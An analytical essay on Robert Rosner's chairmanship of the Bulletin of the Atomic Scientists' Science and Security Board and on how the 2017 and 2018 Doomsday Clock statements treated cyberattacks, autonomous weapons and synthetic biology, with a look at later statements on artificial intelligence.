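# Robert Rosner and the technology warnings in the 2017 and 2018 Doomsday Clock statements

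## The Doomsday Clock, its board and Robert Rosner

The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic clock on which midnight represents a human-made catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher in Chicago, owns the Clock and announces its time each January with a written explanation called the Clock statement. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board moved the Clock from three minutes to midnight to two and a half in January 2017, and to two in January 2018. Both statements are mostly about nuclear weapons and climate change, but each has a section on "emerging technologies", the board's heading for cyberattacks, autonomous machines and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms through their genes). Robert Rosner, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, was co-chair of the board when it issued the 2017 statement and sole chair when it issued the 2018 statement.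 How much of the technology warnings can be attributed to him depends on how the board works and how the Bulletin prepares the statements.

### Origin of the Clock

The Bulletin grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the physicists Leo Szilard and James Franck and several colleagues signed a report in June 1945 urging the US government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area and then use the threat of it to press Japan to surrender. Nearly 70 project employees signed a second petition against using the bomb, but neither document had any effect. After Hiroshima was destroyed, the scientists met to discuss how to inform the public about what they had made, and by September they had founded the Bulletin, which began as a mimeographed newsletter.

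In 1947 the newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. Martyl Langsdorf, who mostly painted abstract landscapes, drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, partly because that position "looked good to [her] eye". The setting has since ranged from 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, to 85 seconds in 2026.

### Who sets the time

For the Clock's first 26 years, Eugene Rabinowitch, a Manhattan Project scientist and the Bulletin's first editor, decided whether to move the hand. He talked with scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his thinking in the magazine. He died in 1973. Rachel Bronson, who became the Bulletin's chief executive in 2015, said in an interview for The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the responsibility then passed to the Science and Security Board. However, the board has existed under that name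 only since 2008, when a vote split the original Board of Directors into a Governing Board and the Science and Security Board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*. Between 1973 and 2008, the directors presumably moved the hand.

Today the Science and Security Board has 18 members and meets twice a year. Its members consult colleagues in their own fields and the Board of Sponsors, a separate and more ceremonial body, but make the decisions themselves. Albert Einstein founded the Board of Sponsors in 1948, according to ASU News, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its first chair. In 2017 and 2018 it included 15 Nobel laureates.

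The board sets the time by judgement rather than by a formula. Bronson told The Walrus that the time does not come from feeding data into computers, although many board members do this in their own research. They ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. In an FAQ that TRANSCEND reprinted, the Bulletin compares itself to "a doctor making a diagnosis". It says it looks at data as a physician looks at lab tests, considers factors that are harder to quantify, and then forms an overall view.

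The board publishes no weights for nuclear, climate and technological danger, so nobody can recompute the Clock's time for 2017 or 2018 without the new technologies. The only available evidence of how much those technologies counted is the reasons the board gives, their order and the space it spends on each.

### How a statement is written

Each statement opens with a foreword that Bronson signed and dated, as executive director and publisher in January 2017 and as president and CEO a year later. The longer text that follows is addressed to the "leaders and citizens of the world" and is written on behalf of the whole board.

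In both forewords, Bronson described how that longer text was put together. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), she thanked the editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, for "pulling together this document" and reflecting the board's views. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), she wrote that his "talented pen" had helped to combine wide-ranging contributions and had let a large group of experts "speak with one voice". So members contribute material, and Mecklin, a career journalist and magazine editor named on both title pages, turns it into a single text. Bronson did not explain who supplied which passage or how members settled disagreements over wording. Neither statement contains a dissent or a separate opinion.

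The bylines don't help establish Rosner's share of the writing either. *Three Minutes and Counting*, a magazine's reprint of the January 2015 statement, credits Eden, Rosner and thirteen colleagues. The Bulletin's website now credits the 2016 statement to the board alone, but a copy of the original posting lists twelve people (Eden, Rosner and colleagues, 2016). Rosner is second in both lists, but the names after his are in roughly alphabetical order, so his place most likely reflects his office rather than a larger share of the writing.

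No sentence in a Clock statement can therefore count as Rosner's own. As co-chair or chair he put his name to the whole statement, and presumably he found nothing in it intolerable. It is unknown whether he wrote, requested or merely accepted the lines on autonomous weapons or gene editing. The same caution applies to Bronson's forewords, which are hers and not the board's. Evidence of Rosner's personal views has to come from what he said or signed himself. Even then he was partly acting in his official role, since the board's responsibilities include representing the Bulletin to the press in coordination with its chief executive.

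### Rosner's career and his years as chair

Rosner is a theoretical physicist who earned his doctorate at Harvard and joined the University of Chicago in 1987. He mainly studies plasmas, the electrically charged gases that make up the sun and other stars, and how they flow and carry magnetic fields. The equations for these flows can rarely be solved by hand, and much of his work has been computational. UChicago News' *Robert Rosner* highlights his role in developing high-performance simulation tools.

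He was also chief scientist (2002 to 2005) and then director (2005 to 2009) of Argonne National Laboratory, a large US Department of Energy laboratory outside Chicago. He later became the founding director of the Energy Policy Institute at Chicago. His policy work has dealt with the future of nuclear power, the handling of spent nuclear fuel and the electrification of transport. He and Steve Miller of Harvard, a fellow board member, directed a project on the global future of nuclear energy for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) announced Bronson's appointment, it introduced Rosner as a "nuclear power expert".

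Rosner had long experience in scientific computing and nuclear energy policy when he began working on the Clock. None of his biographies mentions research on artificial intelligence, computer security or biology.

The exact dates of Rosner's chairmanship are uncertain. Robert Socolow, a Princeton specialist in climate mitigation, chaired the board until 2013, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) later welcomed him back as a member. By 2 February 2015 Rosner was co-chair with Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar of nuclear weapons policy. They were still co-chairs in March 2016, when Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016) reposted a notice about new members, and in January 2017. By January 2018 Eden was an ordinary member and Rosner was sole chair. He held the post in July 2019 and on 27 January 2021, when he helped to unveil that year's setting (Kranking, *Hands of Doomsday Clock stay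 at '100 seconds to midnight'*), so he was also chair for the January 2020 announcement. He gave up the chair at some point before 1 December 2022, when Spinazze (2022) announced for the Bulletin that he and Eden had left the board at the end of their terms. Sharon Squassoni and Daniel Holz were co-chairs by then. Rosner has since been a member of the Board of Sponsors, according to the American Physical Society's *Robert Rosner*.

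### What the members knew about

Both statements end with biographies of the board members, fifteen in 2017 and nineteen in 2018. The table sorts the members by the main field their biographies describe. A few could fit in more than one row, such as Ramamurti Rajaraman, a particle physicist who works on fissile materials.

| Main field | January 2017 | Added by January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, materials and security | Lynn Eden, Rod Ewing, Steve Miller, Ramamurti Rajaraman, Sharon Squassoni | Jon Wolfsthal |
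| Climate | Sivan Kartha, Raymond Pierrehumbert, Susan Solomon, Richard Somerville, David Titley | Elizabeth Kolbert |
| Astrophysics and cosmology | Robert Rosner, Lawrence Krauss | Daniel Holz |
| Cyber policy | Herb Lin | |
| Public health and biological preparedness | Suzet McKinney | |
| Intelligence | Jennifer Sims | |
| International affairs and energy | | Rachel Bronson |

Krauss sat on the board because he chaired the Board of Sponsors, and Bronson sat on it in 2018 because of her post at the Bulletin.

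Two members had a professional interest in the dangers that the board grouped under emerging technologies. Lin, of Stanford, studied offensive operations in cyberspace, especially their use as instruments of national policy. McKinney had directed emergency preparedness at Chicago's public health department and advised the US Department of Defense on preparing for biological terrorism. Her expertise was in responding to outbreaks and attacks rather than genetic engineering. No biography in either year mentions work on artificial intelligence or robotics. Autonomous machines were the only one of the three technologies in the 2017 and 2018 texts for which the board had no specialist.

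That does not make the warnings wrong, but it does make the passages on autonomy weak evidence about how quickly the technology would advance. They still carry the authority of people experienced in catastrophic risk and arms control. The members consulted people outside the board, and several members knew a great deal about how governments handle weapons, which is much of what matters in deciding whether a machine should be allowed to fire one. The Bulletin later filled part of the gap. While Rosner was still chair, the board added Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general who wrote a book on the technology of future war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Welcoming new board members*.

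### Technology in the Clock before 2017

The idea that the Bulletin should address dangers other than nuclear weapons is nearly as old as the magazine. In her 2017 foreword, Bronson recalled that Rabinowitch saw responding to the "Pandora's box of modern science" as one of its purposes. She gave no date for the phrase, and it describes the magazine's mission, whereas the Clock at first measured only nuclear danger.

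The Clock's scope formally widened in January 2007, when the board's predecessor moved the hand to five minutes to midnight, citing a second nuclear age and, for the first time, climate change, which the Bulletin's timeline calls "a dire challenge to humanity". A copy of the January 2013 statement in Little Green Footballs' *An Open Letter to President Obama* (2013) shows that by then the note introducing each statement described the Clock as an indicator of danger from nuclear weapons, climate change and "new technologies emerging in other domains", a phrase that named no particular technology. The Bulletin had not quite settled on that wording, since its press release of February 2015 still described the third category as "emerging technologies in the life sciences".

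The January 2015 statement was more specific. Under the heading "Dealing with emerging technological threats", the board began with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where doctors had largely known what to do but institutions had responded badly. It argued that in an age of synthetic biology governments needed to react faster to new diseases and possible bioterrorism. It also thought cyberattacks could destabilise governments and financial institutions and inflame international tensions. The board was more guarded about artificial intelligence, reporting that "a number of prominent individuals" had expressed concern about human command and control of the technology in the coming decades, but not saying whether it shared their concern.

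A year later, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board wrote in its own voice that biotechnology, cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", could all create risk on a global scale. In both years, the board said that science was producing dual-use technologies, which can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends, faster than society was learning to control them. Both times it called for stronger regulators and for new institutions to explore how people might misuse such technologies.

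None of this visibly moved the Clock in 2015 or 2016. In 2015 the board moved it from five minutes to midnight to three, citing unchecked climate change and the modernisation of nuclear arsenals. In 2016 the board left it at three minutes, again citing nuclear weapons and climate change, which it called humanity's "two most pressing existential threats". Technology was the last subject in both statements, and the proposal for new institutions was the last recommendation.

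The board had also reached these views without its later specialists, McKinney and Lin. McKinney joined in March 2016, two months after that year's statement, and Lin is not in the byline of either the 2015 or the 2016 statement. Both were members by January 2017, and the board was about to write more about the technologies they knew best, largely because of what had happened during the American election.

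## The January 2017 statement: two and a half minutes to midnight

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the board's statement on 26 January 2017, six days after Donald Trump became president. The 30-second move brought the Clock to its closest setting since 1953, when it stood at two minutes to midnight and both superpowers began testing thermonuclear weapons. The board had never before moved the hand by less than a full minute. It explained that it did so this time because Trump had been president for only a few days, the Senate had not yet confirmed many of his cabinet nominees, and he had had little time to take official action. The board thought his words and his choice of nominees were enough to justify the smaller move.

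### Reasons for the move

The board began with nuclear weapons and climate change, which it called humanity's most pressing existential threats. The United States and Russia, which held more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, were modernising their forces and not negotiating seriously about reducing them. North Korea had carried out its fourth and fifth nuclear tests, and India and Pakistan were in a tense standoff over Kashmir. The board found the climate outlook "somewhat less dismal", since countries had begun to act on the Paris Agreement and global carbon dioxide emissions had stayed roughly flat in 2016. But it saw little appetite for the further cuts it thought necessary. Trump had made disturbing comments about the use and spread of nuclear weapons and expressed disbelief in the scientific consensus on climate change.

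The board explained that the statements of a single person, particularly one not yet in office, had not historically influenced its decision, but that wavering public confidence in the democratic institutions needed to deal with major threats did. Cyberattacks and deception campaigns, apparently directed by the Russian government against the US election, had cast doubt on American democracy and Russian intentions. The board concluded that this had made the world more dangerous than a year earlier, and moved the hand "for these reasons".

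The board therefore cited Russian cyber operations as one reason for moving the clock, though their role was indirect. In this passage, it was worried about trust in the governments that control nuclear arsenals and emissions, not about physical damage from hacking. It did not mention autonomous machines or biology among its reasons.

### The four technological threats

Those subjects come later, in a four-paragraph section of about 350 words headed "Potential threats from emerging technologies". More than half of the section covers elections and computer security, about 80 words cover autonomous machines, and one sentence covers synthetic biology. The board wrote more about nuclear power as a source of low-carbon electricity.

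The section opens with the election. US intelligence agencies had concluded in December that Russia intervened to help Trump. The board thought that fake news, the theft and release of politically sensitive emails, and "information monocultures" (a term it did not define) might have illegitimately affected the result. It described harm to an informed electorate, which decides policy on nuclear weapons, climate change and other issues. Of the four dangers, the board treated only this one as having already happened. It warned that similar attacks on other democracies could undermine belief in representative government and so endanger "humanity as a whole".

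The board then discussed hacking in general, by private groups as well as governments. It named financial activity, national power grids, power stations (including nuclear ones) and the personal freedoms that depend on privacy as possible targets. It gave no date and described no particular attack, but it seems to have regarded the danger as already present, since it wrote that sophisticated hacking "has the potential" to do such damage.

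On autonomous machines, the board started with a benefit, efficient self-driving cars, and added that the same growing abilities brought new risks that needed careful management. It called lethal autonomous weapons, which would decide to kill without human input or supervision, "particularly worrisome". It expected that if these risks became existential, they would do so in "coming decades", but it did not explain how. Such weapons might speed up a conflict between nuclear powers or make mass killing cheap, but the board mentioned neither possibility, and it is hard to see how a battlefield danger would come to threaten a civilisation without some step of this kind.

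In its sentence on synthetic biology, the board likewise wrote that advances such as Crispr, a gene-editing tool, had great positive potential and also a "dark side", which included creating bioweapons and other dangerous manipulation of genetic material. The board did not discuss who might make such weapons, how difficult it would be or when it might happen.

### Artificial intelligence and the word "existential"

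The term "artificial intelligence" appears in Bronson's foreword but not in the board's own text. Bronson wrote that future innovation in biology, artificial intelligence and the cyber realm "may pose similar global challenges" to nuclear technology and rising temperatures. She added that the problems were "not yet fully realized" and that the board was watching them closely.

The board had used the term "artificial intelligence" in 2015 and 2016, so its choice of "autonomous machine systems" in 2017 narrowed the subject. Artificial intelligence includes software that only analyses or advises, while an autonomous machine acts without an operator. Nobody explained the change. It may reflect only an editor's preference, but it means the 2017 statement isn't evidence that the board warned about artificial intelligence in general, let alone about machines more intelligent than people.

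The board's central claim about autonomous machines was that, without good governance, including appropriate regulation, the threats could become existential, which it defined as dangerous to the whole of humanity or to "modern civilization as we know it". This definition does not require extinction. Mecklin, who edited the statement, made the same point much later in an interview for Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*, saying that a few people might survive a full-scale nuclear war but civilisation would be over. In its closing paragraph, the board extended its claim to "a host of emerging technologies". It said the potentially existential threats from these were limited for the time being, and asked only that people monitor them and, as far as possible, anticipate them.

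This is a cautious position, and much of it is about regulators rather than machines. The board gave no probability and didn't describe adequate regulation, so later events could hardly prove the position wrong. It also doesn't fit well with the paragraph on elections. Attacks on elections were already under way, and if they could endanger humanity as a whole, they come close to meeting the board's definition of an existential threat.

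### How much the technologies counted

The statement ends with seven demands that the board wanted citizens to make of their leaders:

1. The United States and Russia should return to negotiations on reducing nuclear arms and limit their modernisation programmes.
2. The two countries should lower the alert levels of their nuclear weapons and stop provocative military exercises.
3. Governments should sharply cut greenhouse gas emissions and keep warming to 2 degrees Celsius or less, as promised in Paris.
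4. The Trump administration should acknowledge climate change and redouble US efforts against it.
5. The United States, China, Russia and others should engage with North Korea to reduce nuclear risks.
6. Countries with commercial nuclear power should deal responsibly with its safety and waste.
7. Countries should work together to create institutions that explore and address catastrophic misuse of new technologies.

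The last demand repeats a proposal from the two previous statements. The board's only new support for it was the American election, which the board thought showed that the potential for misuse was real. The board did not ask for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons or for rules on gene editing.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release, *It is now two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), gave technology even less weight. It led with Trump's words on nuclear weapons and climate change. It quoted much of the board's opening argument but replaced the passage on Russian cyber operations with an ellipsis. It included comments from Bronson, Krauss and the climate specialist David Titley, but none from the co-chairs, Eden and Rosner.

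Krauss and Titley also explained the decision in a New York Times opinion piece, *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight* (2017). They wrote that the Bulletin had never before advanced the Clock "largely because of the statements of a single person". This wording is stronger than the press release's "in part" and the board's text, which made the point indirectly, through public confidence. The other factors they listed included nuclear arsenals, the Iran deal, relations with Russia and the climate. They mentioned election interference only as one of several disputes between Washington and Moscow, and did not mention artificial intelligence or biology.

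Technology got some attention on the day of the announcement. Santini's report for the news agency AFP, *Symbolic 'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2017), quoted a Bulletin summary that mentioned a security landscape "colored by increasingly sophisticated technology". Krauss told reporters that Russian interference was symbolic of a "deeper global threat" from cybertechnology. Two days later, an interviewer asked him what had gone into the decision, and he included "even looking at new emerging technologies" before giving several nuclear reasons, according to the transcript in KLCC's *Doomsday Clock Closest To Midnight Since 1954* (2017).

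Some readers nevertheless learned that artificial intelligence had helped to move the Clock. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that one factor was a new mix of technological threats, "from artificial intelligence to election hacking". It quoted Bronson's foreword accurately, but then said that the report itself warned about artificial intelligence, and quoted sentences that the board had written about autonomous machines. In *Doomsday Clock*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, Davey (2017) named artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and biotechnology as growing existential threats, without quite claiming that they had caused the move. Other accounts left these technologies out. Quartz attributed the decision to Trump's election, his view of climate change and his apparent wish for an arms race,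 and the MacArthur Foundation, which helps to fund the Bulletin, gave only nuclear weapons and climate as the reason.

The narrower accounts are closer to the board's text, although they leave out the role of Russian hacking. The board's published reasons for moving the clock half a minute include neither autonomous weapons nor gene editing, though it may have discussed both at length in private.

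### The case for grouping the risks

The board's main argument for including the technology warnings was that the risks share a cause. It wrote that technology "continues to outpace humanity's capacity to control it", while many citizens were losing faith in the institutions that were supposed to make science work for them. On this view, a nuclear arsenal, a coal-burning power station and a gene-editing kit all raise the same problem, because people can build and use each of them faster than governments can agree on limits. The board saw expert advice as part of the remedy and was extremely concerned that governments, including the incoming US administration, were willing to ignore it.

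The board also thought that one danger could make another worse. Voters influence nuclear and climate policy, and they can't do this well if they have been misled about the facts. Bronson's foreword gave a more direct example, in which a Pakistani minister read a fabricated news story about Israel and responded with a tweet "flexing Pakistan's nuclear muscle". No war followed, but the incident shows how false information could reach someone with influence over nuclear weapons within hours.

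This second argument is a good reason to discuss hacking and false news alongside nuclear war. It is a much weaker reason to include autonomous machines and synthetic biology, because the board did not connect them to the older dangers. The case for including them depends on the argument about slow institutions, which is plausible but so broad that it would justify including almost any powerful invention. Sharing a cause also doesn't mean that the dangers can be measured on the same scale. A doctor can sensibly discuss smoking and asbestos together because both cause lung disease, but nobody would expect a single number to describe a patient's exposure to both.

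### Objections to a single clock

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023) that the Clock is a poor symbol for climate change. Midnight suggests a sudden end, which suits nuclear war reasonably well, although even then there would be many survivors. Climate change is a "slow disaster" that will unfold over decades or centuries, with no single moment when the world ends. Nuclear danger can also rise and fall within weeks, but warming can't ease that quickly, so Wellerstein wondered when the Bulletin would ever feel confident enough to turn the hand back. He thought a rising temperature graph was a better symbol for climate change.

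The technologies in the 2017 statement fit the clock metaphor poorly in other ways. Damage to public trust has no obvious point that would count as midnight, and the board itself placed the worst risks of autonomous machines decades away. People read the clock as a measure of present danger, so it is unclear how a danger that is small now but might be enormous in 2050 should affect it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker was more hostile to such lists. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people have limited resources, brainpower and anxiety. In his view, listing climate change and nuclear war alongside exotic scenarios with tiny or unknown probabilities makes the real problems seem less urgent, because people tend to treat equally imaginable events as equally likely. He also thought the fear itself could do harm. One reason the great powers refuse to promise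 not to use nuclear weapons first, he wrote, is that they want to keep them available against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

Pinker did not mention the Clock in that essay, and some of his targets are missing from the 2017 statement. He compared the fear that artificial intelligence would annihilate humanity to the Y2K computer scare of 1999, whereas the board had written about regulation and weapons. His point about dilution is harder to dismiss, but the board had partly allowed for it by calling nuclear weapons and climate change the most pressing threats and the technological ones limited. His point about nuclear policy seems to me more serious, because the board described attacks on elections as a danger to all humanity without considering how a nuclear state might use that description. Eric Chivian (2018), a co-founder of International Physicians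 for the Prevention of Nuclear War, replied to Pinker on the Bulletin's website that people who don't recognise a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it. That is true of real dangers, but it doesn't help anyone decide which dangers to list.

Another complaint is that the Clock measures nothing definite. In the New Statesman (2023), the journalist James Ball asked where its formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. He also pointed out that it had never been set further than 17 minutes from midnight, which he compared to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99.

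People at the Bulletin have conceded most of this. In January 2018 Krauss told The New Republic, for its article *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, that the number was "frankly arbitrary" and not a scientific quantity like the mass of the proton. He thought the direction of the hand mattered more than its position, and that the clock was meant to alert the public to dangers it doesn't normally consider. He also acknowledged that future moves might be smaller because people want some "real estate" left before doomsday. If so, the size of a move depends partly on how much room remains, and thirty seconds in 2017 can't be compared with two minutes in 2015.

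Krauss later criticized the Clock himself. Walt (2023), in *The ‘Doomsday Clock’ just moved 90 seconds to midnight*, quoted him calling it a successful publicity stunt whose setting now depended more on policy questions than scientific ones. According to The Spectator, Krauss wrote that it was time to retire the Clock.

Those who still defend the Clock see it as a judgement and a way to start a debate. In her 2017 foreword, Bronson hoped that the new setting would raise the level of conversation and help citizens hold their leaders responsible. In a 2021 interview, republished in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), she asked how anyone could compare nuclear risk with climate change or advances in artificial intelligence, and answered that experts in all these subjects debate them and then set nuance aside. Mecklin told Salon that the Clock brought an explanation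 of existential risk to tens of millions of people or more, and he challenged critics to name anything else that did. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Joseph Cirincione, a former president of the Ploughshares Fund, an anti-nuclear foundation, doubted that a move of a few seconds meant much but said he would keep the Clock because no alternative had come close to its reach.

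This is a fair answer to Ball, since a judgement can be worth hearing without a formula, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of comparing unlike risks. Judging only whether the world has become safer or more dangerous is easy when every danger moves the same way. In 2017 the board saw nuclear relations getting worse, a mixed year for the climate, an attack on an election, and technological threats that were still limited. The members still had to decide how much each mattered to judge whether the overall danger had risen or fallen.

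## The January 2018 statement: two minutes to midnight

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the board's next statement on 25 January 2018, with Rosner now sole chair. The board moved the hand another 30 seconds, to two minutes to midnight, matching the 1953 setting as the closest the Clock had ever been. The board had explained in 2017 why it moved the hand by only half a minute, but in 2018 it gave no reason for the size of the move and cited "the extraordinary danger of the current moment".

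### The case for moving the Clock

The board wrote that the greatest risks of 2017 had arisen "in the nuclear realm". North Korea had tested what experts believed was a true two-stage thermonuclear device in September and, two months later, a missile with an estimated range of more than 8,000 kilometres. Rhetoric and provocative actions by both the United States and North Korea had made nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more likely. For the first time in many years, the United States and Russia were not negotiating on nuclear arms control. Bronson likewise wrote in her foreword that the nuclear landscape "takes center stage".

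The board turned next to climate change, which it conceded might seem a less immediate danger. But greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise again in 2017 after leveling off for a few years, and the Trump administration had announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The board was somewhat reassured that other countries had stayed in.

The board devoted one sentence to technology, the third element, writing that technological change was disrupting democracies around the world as states sought to use "information technologies as weapons", for instance in online deception campaigns against elections. The board then said that the situation it had described "would, in itself, justify" moving the hand, and added that recent US actions had worsened a breakdown in the international order.

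The board's published reasons for the move therefore again included information warfare but not autonomous weapons or gene editing. The board presented the nuclear, climate and information dangers together as justifying the move, so we can't tell whether the first two would have been enough. However, technology looks like a supporting reason, because the board's opening sentence blamed world leaders only for their response to nuclear war and climate change, and the board named only those two again when it explained what the new setting was meant to achieve.

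Some contemporary accounts gave technology a larger role. DW's *Scientists move 'Doomsday Clock' to 2 minutes to midnight* listed "disruptive new technologies" as a reason alongside nuclear tensions and global warming, without limiting them to information technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Rewinding the Doomsday Clock* (2018) was closer to the board's text and listed climate change, tension between nuclear-armed countries and a general loss of trust in government institutions as the reasons.

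### "Emerging technologies and global risk"

The board returned to technology near the end of the statement, in a section of about 320 words. It first described the public's declining trust in politics, journalism, science and even "facts themselves", which it blamed partly on the abuse of information technology. It also repeated its 2017 argument that hacking and disinformation threaten democracy by misleading voters.

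In 2018 the board criticised companies, which it had not done in 2017. It wrote that corporate leaders at Facebook, Google and established media outlets had been slow to prevent misuse of their services and to protect citizens from manipulation. It gave no examples and asked nothing specific of the companies. It proposed that governments agree on measures to penalise "all cross-border subversions of democracy".

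The statement then covers hacking, autonomous weapons and synthetic biology in one long sentence. The board worried about sophisticated hacking of the "Internet of Things", a term that usually means everyday objects with an internet connection, such as thermostats and cameras. The board used it more broadly, to include the computers that control major financial and power infrastructure as well as "more than 20 billion personal devices". It cited no source for this number, which would be more than two devices for every person alive. The board also worried about "autonomous weaponry" that decides to kill without human supervision, and the possible misuse of synthetic biology, including Crispr, which the board now called "revolutionary". It wrote that all of these "already pose potential global security risks".

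The board quoted the closing warning of its 2017 section on technology, added that the pace of change had, if anything, increased, and concluded that "our warning holds for 2018". The table compares the technology sections of the two statements.

| Subject | January 2017 | January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the danger | "limited at the current time" | Risks that exist "already" |
| Possible severity | Threats from autonomous machines could become existential "in coming decades" | Security risks "could expand" without strong institutions |
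| Task for governments | Monitor the threats and try to anticipate them | Also find better collective ways to manage the technologies |
| Autonomous machines | About 80 words, starting with self-driving cars | A 12-word clause about weapons |
| Election interference | By Russia | By no named country |
| Technology companies | Not criticised | Criticised, with Facebook and Google as examples |

Moving from monitoring a technology to managing it is a real change, because managing it requires governments to agree on limits and enforce them, whereas experts can monitor it without anyone's permission.

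The change in how the board described the danger is less clear. It presented the risks as closer in time but used milder language about their severity. In the 2018 technology section, the word "existential" appears only in the quotation from the year before. The board's new phrase, "global security risks", can include serious risks that don't endanger civilisation. An editor condensing the subject may have caused this difference unintentionally.

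The board also offered little support for the word "already". It described no 2017 event involving autonomous weapons or gene editing. It didn't mention that year's WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, which disrupted hospitals and shipping and would have been good evidence for its point about infrastructure.

Neither the board's text nor Bronson's foreword uses the words "artificial intelligence". The board had already narrowed its subject to autonomous machines in 2017, and it now narrowed it again to autonomous weapons. Other organisations did use the term. In its *Comment on Doomsday Clock at 2 Minutes to Midnight* (2018), published on the day of the announcement, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk named artificial intelligence and biotechnology as technologies that promise great benefits but "also pose novel dangers".

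### The two recommendations on technology

The board ended the statement with ten "common-sense actions". Six concerned nuclear weapons, two climate change, and the last two technology. In 2017, one of seven had concerned technology.

In its ninth recommendation, the board asked the international community for new protocols to discourage and penalise the use of information technology to undermine trust in political institutions, the media, science and "the existence of objective reality itself". It reasoned that deception campaigns make democracies less able to agree on policies against nuclear war and climate change.

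This would be difficult to carry out because an international protocol needs the consent of governments, including those that run the deception campaigns. The recommendation is also broader than the section it summarises, which covers only subversion across borders. Without that limit, a government could invoke such a protocol against its own critics, and the board did not explain who would decide when criticism of an institution becomes an attack on it. The companies did not keep moving in the direction the board wanted, and eight years later, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *In Depth* (2026), the board complained that many media platforms were "pulling back on commitments to moderate content".

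The tenth recommendation repeats the proposal of earlier years for institutions to "explore and address" catastrophic misuse of new technologies. In 2017 the board had cited the American election in support of it. In 2018 the board covered election interference separately and applied the proposal to autonomous weapons and synthetic biology, neither of which its 2017 demands had mentioned. It still did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it did not specify whether the new institutions should be able to inspect laboratories, forbid experiments or only publish advice.

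### From "emerging" to "disruptive" technologies

People now often call the third group of dangers behind the Clock "disruptive technologies". In the 2018 document, the board used "emerging technologies", and "disruptive technologies" appears only in Bronson's biography and in the Bulletin's description of itself on a back page. The equivalent page in the Bulletin's 2017 document had "emerging technologies", so the organisation changed its wording between the two announcements, before the board did.

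The new label spread during 2018. In a November essay introducing an issue of the magazine, Mecklin applied it to "cyberweapons, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and advanced robotics, among others". The former California governor Jerry Brown became the Bulletin's executive chair that month. In his letter for its *Annual Report 2018*, he called disruptive technologies "potentially catastrophic".

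Mecklin's essay also suggested ways the newer technologies could worsen the existing danger of war. He asked whether artificial intelligence combined with cyberweapons might undermine the strategic nuclear balance, and whether swarms of cooperating drones might give some countries a sudden battlefield advantage. The 2017 and 2018 statements did not make these links.

The Clock statements followed later, in the standard editor's note that each carries on what the Clock indicates. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), this note still referred to "new technologies emerging in other domains". The Bulletin's *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020) used "disruptive technologies" instead.

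The board never fully abandoned the older term. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) opens with a reference to "a variety of emerging technologies". The group of dangers had also changed by 2026, when the board discussed biological threats separately and its section on disruptive technologies covered artificial intelligence, satellites, missile defence and cuts to American research funding. The newer word suits a list that includes missile defence because "disruptive" describes a technology's effect on what already exists and, unlike "emerging", does not suggest that the technology has yet to fully arrive.

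### Artificial intelligence in later statements

In 2019 the board left the Clock at two minutes and emphasized information warfare, which it thought had made both nuclear and climate risks worse. A year later, with Rosner still chair, it wrote that artificial intelligence was "progressing at a frenzied pace". It was still concerned about weapons that kill without supervision, and now also about the use of artificial intelligence in military command and control. It insisted that people should keep firm control of nuclear weapons.

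By January 2024 chatbots had made the subject familiar to the public. In that year's statement, the board called artificial intelligence "a paradigmatic disruptive technology". Without taking a side, it reported that some respected experts feared an existential risk, while others thought such claims distracted from harms already occurring. In 2025 it discussed how militaries were using artificial intelligence for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, and asked how far countries would let machines make decisions to kill, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

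The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) contains a broader warning. Its opening paragraph lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" beside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The board warns that AI could help design pathogens "to which humans have no effective defenses". It also discusses false information, the tendency of language models to make things up, and the adoption of AI by the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces. It accuses the Trump administration of "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety" for revoking an executive order on AI.

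Two of the four recommendations for 2026 mention artificial intelligence. The board wanted countries to cooperate against the use of AI to create biological threats, and it wanted the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military use of AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". In the longer section on disruptive technologies, the board explained that requiring a human to make the final decision might not be enough, because "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems", whose workings nobody can inspect, "could present a serious danger".

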